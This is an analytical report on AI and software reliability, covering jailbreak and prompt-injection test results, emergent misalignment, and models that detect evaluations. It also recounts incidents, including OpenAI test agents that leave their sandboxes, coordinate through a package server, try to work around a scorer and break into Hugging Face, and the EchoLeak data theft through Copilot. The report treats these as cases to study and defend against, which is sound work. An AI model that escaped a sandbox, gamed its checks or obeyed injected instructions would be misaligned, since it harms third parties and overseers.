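The most direct evidence that defences are improving comes from AISI, whose experts attack new models for the British government. They look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons took about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and protection varied widely between companies and between kinds of request.

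Two models are too few to show a trend, and seven hours is not much work for a determined group. Once someone finds a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it. Even so, the time needed to find a jailbreak is close to the measure Böhme recommended for software, the cost of the next successful attack, and the later model was clearly better on that measure.

Some of the gain comes from classifiers that filter the main model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a trial in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. Nobody found a single technique that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%,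 while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. It added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 participants, four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If testing had ended with the first trial, the classifiers would have had a perfect record. They were still a large improvement, since most participants failed at something that had been easy without them.

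### Injection rates in system cards

Prompt injection has become harder too, according to the system cards that companies publish with new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from Anthropic's card of July 2026, based on a Gray Swan test. They give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
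|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, was 5.5%. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the test draws on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Because this collection is fixed, the result may make a model look more secure than it is if the model has learned to resist attacks like these.

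Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier and different Gray Swan test, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so attempts are evidently not independent, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve, and evaluators have to measure that directly.

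Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. Attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 2.3%, even if future attackers are no better than the testers.

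Companies choose what to test and report. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use with an attacker that adapts to the model's responses, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score, 0.963, for known attacks on one kind of use. Outsiders cannot easily run the missing tests themselves. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that researchers seldom publish their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse, so nobody else can run them on the next model.

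Results also depend on the style of attack. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% with single messages to 73.3% in conversations, while the rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. The two tests therefore rank these two models in opposite order.

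Gray Swan now runs its own public tracker, which gives some independent support for the companies' claims. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that Anthropic's models did almost as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the second competition, so a company can improve greatly within a few generations. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

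### More attacks, or more kinds of attack

Developers achieve much of this improvement by training models on attacks. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learns alongside the models that defend against it. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the second competition's arena, where people had succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model fails on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections.

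Yet in Anthropic's comparison the same GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.1% of single attempts. That test used indirect injections, so the kind of attack may explain part of the difference. But we would also expect such a gap if a model learns mainly to resist the attacker it trained with, as KataGo did.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether collecting more successful attacks produces a better defence. The researchers set two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning and tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the larger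 collection in 47.5% of the test tasks, and against the other copy in 27.5%.

This is probably because PISmith kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers had been rewarded for variety, but the reward measured only wording, so they could earn it by rephrasing the same attack. He and colleagues therefore built an attacker that earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a method not yet in its collection. Persistent attackers succeeded against agents trained with the full system in at most 10% of the test tasks, and these agents completed ordinary work about as often as before.

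The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups, but the experiment had only 40 test tasks. The headline difference, 19 tasks against 11, comes from one set-up, and in the other three the two defences were only one or two tasks apart. The new system changed both how the agent trains and which attacks it trains on, so its overall result does not isolate the benefit of variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the adaptive attackers ran on a small model, and that attackers with a bigger budget might get through more often. The explanation is plausible and fits the Go results, but these numbers alone would not establish it.

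### Could separating instructions from data cure injection?

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem that engineers learned to prevent. Suppose a bank's website looks up customers by inserting whatever they type into a command written in SQL, a database language. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command and perhaps read everybody's records. David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and the peak in attacks to around 2010, and says it is now rare.

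Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The bank sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the customer's name separately. The database fixes the command's structure before filling in the blank, so nothing a customer types can become an instruction. David C argues that language models cannot be protected this way because they receive everything as one sequence of tokens. His conclusions vary in strength. He says that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, but also that models are "inherently confusable" and that the risk cannot be mitigated.

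The argument supports the first claim better than the second. A bank clerk also reads the manager's instructions and the customers' letters in the same language, and a customer can sometimes fool him. But he normally knows who sent what, and gives the manager's words more weight. Developers could likewise label every token with its source, in a form that outsiders cannot forge. So the single sequence of tokens is a feature of present designs, and there is no theorem that a model must always confuse its sources.

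Labels alone would not reproduce the database's guarantee, however. Ordinary code in the database enforces the separation for every possible input. In a model, the label would be one more input to a learned function. The model would have to learn to respect the label, and an attacker could search for text that makes it fail to do so. StruQ already marks instructions and data separately and trains the model to obey only the instructions, but Nasr and colleagues broke it in every case they tested. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) predicts that persistent attackers will always evade such defences, but calls this a conjecture. Schneier goes further than the evidence when he writes that we know preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case".

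Even if the labels worked perfectly, a second difficulty would remain, because people want agents to act on what they read. A user who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the instructions in the manual, which a stranger wrote. The agent has to judge from the meaning of each instruction whether it falls within the user's request, since the source of the text does not show this. Some attacks contain no obvious command. The one that defeated Data Sentinel redefined the terms of the task, so that the model did the attacker's task while appearing to do the user's.

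Engineers can get a guarantee like the database's by having ordinary code set the permitted actions before the agent reads any outside text. Nothing it reads after that can lead it to take any other action, even one its user would have wanted.

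## Measurements of how learned systems fail without an attacker

AI systems also fail when nobody is attacking them, and people often say they fail less predictably than ordinary software. The claim is hard to test as stated because "predictable" can mean at least five things. The table applies each meaning to the cash machine's withdrawal check.

| What someone might want to predict | How to measure it | The withdrawal check |
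|---|---|---|
| Whether the system will do the same again | Repeat the task | It will, unless another machine changes the balance |
| Whether the wording matters | Ask for the same thing in other words | It accepts only numbers |
| Which cases will go wrong | Compare the errors with how hard people find each case | Negative amounts, which look no harder than others |
| Whether this particular answer is wrong | Compare stated confidence with results | It states no confidence |
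| How bad a failure can be | Grade each failure by the harm it does | Any sum, unless other code sets a limit |

The withdrawal check has a clear advantage only in the first two rows.

### Repeating and rewording a task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to build twelve measures of how reliably an AI agent behaves. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. The procedure was:

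1. Run each task five times, with the randomness in the model's choice of words turned off where the model allowed it.
2. Rewrite each instruction in five ways that keep its meaning.
3. Make tools fail with a probability of 20%, and separately change the format of the data and the names of the tools.
4. Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is that it succeeded.
5. Have a language model judge whether the agent broke any rules, and how seriously.

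The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings. Rabanser and colleagues kept rule-breaking separate because averaging would hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but the reliability score rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Every model performed inconsistently when it repeated a task. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of solving a problem.

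Most models coped well with broken tools and reformatted data, but they varied much more in how they handled reworded instructions. This is odd, because a broken tool would probably give a human assistant more trouble than a reworded instruction. The latest models were modestly better at handling reworded instructions.

Recent models' confidence ratings tend to match their success rates more closely than older models' did. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence would score perfectly on this measure, and its ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. To be useful for that, ratings must be higher for successes than for failures. Models have generally become better at distinguishing the two on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

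The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These results do not limit how severe a violation could be. By the rule of three, even finding no violations on 26 tasks would be compatible with violations on about 11% of such tasks.

The flat trend in reliability is partly due to how the score is calculated. For each task, consistency of outcomes is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. If a better model succeeds in three of five attempts, its score falls to 0.04, and it has to succeed in all five to get back to 1. A model that starts to succeed at hard tasks some of the time will therefore look less consistent, although it has become more useful. Rabanser and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a capable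 enough model would be reliable anyway, and reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy, which current models have not reached on realistic tasks. The reply is fair, since a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs to know whether it will do the same tomorrow, whatever causes any inconsistency. The study used only one agent design for each set of tasks, so other designs might do better.

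### Whether errors become more erratic on longer tasks

Two models can have the same error rate but fail in different ways. Suppose one always gives the same wrong answers to the same 10% of questions, and another has a 10% chance of error on every question, independently each time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer leaves the first model's error rate at 10% but cuts the second's to 2.8%. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second kind variance.

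Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what share of models' errors comes from variance, meaning inconsistency between repeated answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and collected at least 30 answers to most questions. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers compared different answers to the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in answers with longer reasoning than usual, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

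An unusually long answer may be a sign that the model has lost track of the problem, rather than the cause. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, the share of variance fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. This share can rise even when total error falls. For example, if bias falls from 8 units to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, variance's share rises from 20% to 50% while total error falls from 10 units to 2.

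Erratic errors are easier to repair than systematic ones when the task can be repeated. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. But an agent that has already sent a payment cannot average over repeated attempts. o4-mini dates from 2025, so the size of the effect may differ today.

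### Mistakes on easy tasks

People forgive errors on hard problems more readily, partly because they know to check those answers. In 2024 Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models did better on tasks that people find easy. But even the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy tasks in which they never erred or in which people reliably spotted the errors. Schellaert concluded, in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that asking users to correct the errors "is not the solution", because they trust the models too much.

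The *Nature* paper studied models that are now obsolete. It also gives examples of similar errors in o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples cannot show how often such errors occur. Models have since become far more capable, and the better confidence ratings that Rabanser and colleagues measured address part of the paper's complaint. However, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, observes that models still occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and these failures have a surprisingly large effect on its best-known measurement.

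### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR has a collection of about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It estimates how long each would take a skilled person and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. METR has changed the collection, so only figures from the same version are comparable.

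*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the older version. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the figures for Opus 4.5 on the same version, from before METR corrected a mistake in its method. The figures for Opus 4.6 are from METR's analysis of the newer version.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
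|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 20 min | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |

At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 could complete tasks five times as long as 3.7 Sonnet could, but at an 80% success rate, the tasks it could complete were only seven minutes longer.

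Some of this gap comes from the method. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are often wrong by a factor of two or three, which tends to raise the 50% horizon of the best models and lower the 80% horizon. The curve also has only one slope parameter, so a few failures on very short tasks flatten all of it. When METR treated every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths by a different method, found a much smaller gap for leading models, with horizons of about 2 hours at 50% and 40 minutes at 80%.

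A model can consistently succeed or consistently fail at particular tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. A company that repeatedly gives an agent the same kinds of task could therefore learn which ones not to give it.

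Many uses need far more than 80%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of curve. The formula for METR's curve shows how heavily. If h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness, the horizon at success rate p is

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Fitting this to the two unadjusted figures for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while the adjusted figures give 71 seconds. Neither estimate is very reliable, since one correction for noise almost quadruples the result.

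### How errors build up over many steps

Long tasks are hard to complete reliably partly because they give an agent more chances to make an error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To do so 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can correct its errors, or if the errors cluster in a few tasks. In each row below, the agent gets 1% of steps wrong on average before any corrections.

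| Assumption | Tasks of 100 steps that end with no errors |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and stay uncorrected | 37% |
| The agent repairs nine errors out of ten | 90% |
| It repairs nine out of ten, but also spoils one correct step in 200 | 55% |
| All the errors fall in 1% of tasks, where every step is wrong | 99% |

The third row describes a real concern. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking a model to reconsider can turn right answers into wrong ones, and recommends that testers count these as well as the answers it corrects. It also cites experiments in which a model's earlier errors made later ones more likely. Qwen3 largely avoided this when it reasoned before answering, and its accuracy was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn. This effect matters if the agent could otherwise have recovered, but not if one mistake already ruins the task.

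METR's figures give a rough check on the assumption of independence. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute of a task, the chance of success after t minutes would be e^(−λt) for some constant λ. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). This predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the measured 20, but nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon is 70 minutes.

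So a constant risk does not fit the newer model. Its risk may fall as a task goes on, as the philosopher Toby Ord has argued about AI agents in general. But differences in difficulty between tasks would produce the same pattern, because tasks that are too hard for the agent at any length lower its score on short tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves cannot distinguish between such explanations and that testers need repeated runs of the same tasks. The answer affects how people supervise an agent, since they would want to watch its first few minutes most closely if the risk is highest then.

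### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining a model weakens the evidence from earlier tests, as with Waymo's updates. Even fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can change behaviour that seems unrelated to those examples.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. Fine-tuning that model on risky financial material raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 41%.

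Responsible companies do not deliberately train their models on insecure code or reckless investments, but *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites cases in which the effect arose from reward hacking, where a model earns reward in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. One case involved the kind of training a company uses for its products. The paper also cites an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues on apparent cures, such as mixing in harmless examples or adding harmless training afterwards. The treated models did well on general tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have thought the problem was solved, but the bad behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training material.

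Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after fine-tuning varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity beforehand partly predicts how well it will behave on each one. Other researchers have traced much of the effect to a single direction in that activity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that adding this direction to a well-behaved model misaligned up to 50% of its answers, and that removing it from a misaligned model corrected the misalignment. Developers may eventually be able to monitor such a direction during training. For now, they would be wise to repeat all their tests after fine-tuning, even when its subject is narrow.

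### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a system behaves in the test as it will in use. Programmers can make ordinary software violate this assumption, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Investigators could look for the code responsible. A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and investigators would then have no such code to look for.

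Models can tell tests from real use fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test material and records of real use. For a randomly chosen test and real record, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model with this ability could behave differently when it detects a test, though the ability doesn't prove that it does.

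Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. Running ten times as many tests will only give them a more precise estimate of that 0.1%, when the rate in real tasks is 1%. They would do better to make the tests harder to recognise, or to check a sample of the model's real work.

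### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Learned models are easier to predict than ordinary programs in one respect. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so testers can calculate how likely it was to give a forbidden answer even when it gave a harmless one. The rule of three uses only the number of failures, and the withdrawal check gives testers no similar way to measure how close it came to failing.

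*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, uses these probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 test questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the forbidden answer, and this highest chance grows tenfold whenever the number of questions does. Among ten million questions from users, the most dangerous one would then have a 1% chance.

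Jones and colleagues found that they could predict how often users' questions would exceed a chosen level of danger, even when no question in the test had done so. Their predictions worked well when they extrapolated from only the most extreme test questions, but greatly underestimated the danger when they assumed a log-normal curve. The method also requires future questions to come from the same source as the test questions. Testers have to know which output to look for, so the method would be little help against a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

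**Averages over many tasks** are more regular than individual failures. In January METR (2026) reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. This growth has been steady enough to plan around, although the estimate depends on which tasks are used. The doubling time was 165 days on the older set of tasks, and switching to the newer set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But the bank cannot use a trend in the average to predict which refund its agent will get wrong next week.

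Ordinary programs have also surprised the people who built them. Bell's telephone switches had worked very well for years before the 1990 outage, and makers of commercial compilers did not know about the mistranslations that randomly generated programs exposed within hours. The difference between ordinary programs and learned models is clearer after a failure than before it. Engineers can usually reproduce a failure in an ordinary program, although this can be very hard for timing faults, like the one with two cash machines. With a learned model, a request that failed may work when it is repeated.

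## Investigations of accidents in conventional software and AI agents

Unlike testers, who look for failures that have not happened yet, accident investigators start from a known failure and can often work back through it step by step. After the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost, investigators fed data from the real flight to its navigation software and saw it fail again in the same way. Reports like theirs explain how a fault got past the people and safeguards that should have stopped it.

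### Ariane 5

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board that Lions chaired. The rocket took off on 4 June 1996, flew normally for about 30 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The rocket had two inertial reference units, devices that track its orientation and movement. Both ran the same software on the same hardware. One supplied the data for steering, and the other stood by to take over at once if the first failed. The accident went like this:

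1. Part of the units' software aligned them before launch and had no use after lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that they could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989.
2. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that had worked well.
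3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number that depended on this speed became too large for the 16 bits reserved for it, which can hold nothing above 32,767.
4. The standby unit detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit did the same.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

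The programmers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables that might grow too large, protected four, and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a wide safety margin. This was true of the critical variable on Ariane 4.

Tests could have revealed the mistake, but the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. Full-flight simulations used software stand-ins for the units. The original plan had included the real units, but the project dropped them in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified. Lions' board accepted the reasons as technically valid but found that including the units could have revealed the failure.

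The spare unit gave no protection because it was meant for random hardware breakdowns, the only kind of failure taken seriously in the programme's culture. Knight and Leveson's students wrote different programs, but the spare unit ran a copy of the main unit's program, so both would fail on the same input every time.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel so it can watch the whole machine and block malicious programs. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update made more than 8 million Windows systems crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

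The company sends out descriptions of new attacks as data files, which it can do without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of description introduced that February. That type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because every description had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new description had a specific criterion in that field instead. The program read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

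CrowdStrike had several safeguards, but none of them stopped the file:

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the faulty file |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the new type | Every test description had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test | It used a description that matched any value |
| Checker that inspects each data file | It also assumed that the program would supply 21 values |
| Certification tests for Windows software | They covered each release of the program with the data files of that date, not later files |
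| Check on the length of the list | Missing from the program |
| Gradual release to a few machines first | Not in place for these files |

The tests and the checker look like separate layers of defence, but none of them checked whether the number 21 was correct. Earlier successful releases were also weak evidence that the new file would work, for the reason Ladkin and Littlewood gave: it differed from the old files in the one respect that mattered.

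### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published its account the same day.

One of Cloudflare's products uses a learned model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists the traits, called features, it uses to make this estimate. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network at once to react quickly to new kinds of attack.

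That morning engineers changed the database's permissions to make access control more precise. The query asked for the columns of a certain table without naming the database, because its author had assumed that only one database would reply. After the change the results included duplicates from a second one. The file exceeded the program's limit of 200 features, which had seemed generous when the model used about 60. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, although going from 60 features to over 200 would more than triple it.)

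The failure was in ordinary code, not in the learned model. The code was written in Rust, the memory-safe language that has nearly eliminated one class of flaw in Android. It checked the limit correctly, but nobody had written code to handle a failed check, so the program stopped. Rust could have prevented CrowdStrike's program from reading past the end of its list, but it would not by itself have kept the machines running.

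Some Cloudflare customers still used an older version of the program, which kept running with the same bad file. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away real people. Lions' board had recommended that Ariane's sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error instead of shutting down. That is good advice for a rocket, but a system that keeps running after an error can give wrong answers, as Cloudflare's older program did.

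The engineers first suspected an attack. The permissions had changed on only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Coincidentally, Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran on another company's machines. Most customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on the failing program.

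An outage at Amazon a month earlier also spread through a shared part, the database DynamoDB, on which many of Amazon's other services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes more than 14 hours of disruption, starting late on 19 October. According to InfoQ (2025), the outage began with a dormant defect in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's network addresses.

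### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities in software, so that OpenAI can design suitable safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI ran the test with the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from one another. The agents could install software from a package server inside OpenAI, and that server was connected to the internet.

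This arrangement assumed that the server would do nothing except supply packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

The dates come from OpenAI's two accounts of the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
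|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices an agent using both the messages and the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test whose agents are using the server as a message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brings down the server, and engineers repair it, which also clears the message board |
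| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and the agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved |

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

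Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text that proves success in any task. But they had read about ExploitGym online and wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not do. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so a good deal of the attack was an attempt to get around a check that did not exist.

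OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a simpler motive, finding solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not remove an agent's reason to investigate the scorer.

OpenAI had safeguards that it did not use in these tests. Its products give models standing instructions, run them inside software that manages their work, and have other models review risky actions. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It separately tested the reviewing models on records of the incident and found that they would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says that the monitors it now uses to check models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These claims are plausible, but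 OpenAI made them after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June the staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue.

By July, OpenAI had reason to expect an incident like this one, which it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task had tried to break into the package server to reach links it could not open. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed, or failed to act on, several warnings.

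Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but continued when another agent posted permission. The refusals could not protect Hugging Face because hundreds of other agents continued the attack.

### A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their email and documents. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a prompt-injection flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. A stranger could email an employee instructions meant for the model, and the employee did not have to open the email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's own files, follow the instructions, and pass confidential information to the sender.

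Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, removed links to outside sites from answers, and limited the addresses that the user's browser could contact. Aim's researchers got past all of these. The design assumed that whatever Copilot retrieved would serve only as information, never as instructions. David C's job applicant exploited the same assumption with his CV. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers, so the case is evidence of what could have happened rather than of an accident.

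### Three views of why complex systems fail

After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

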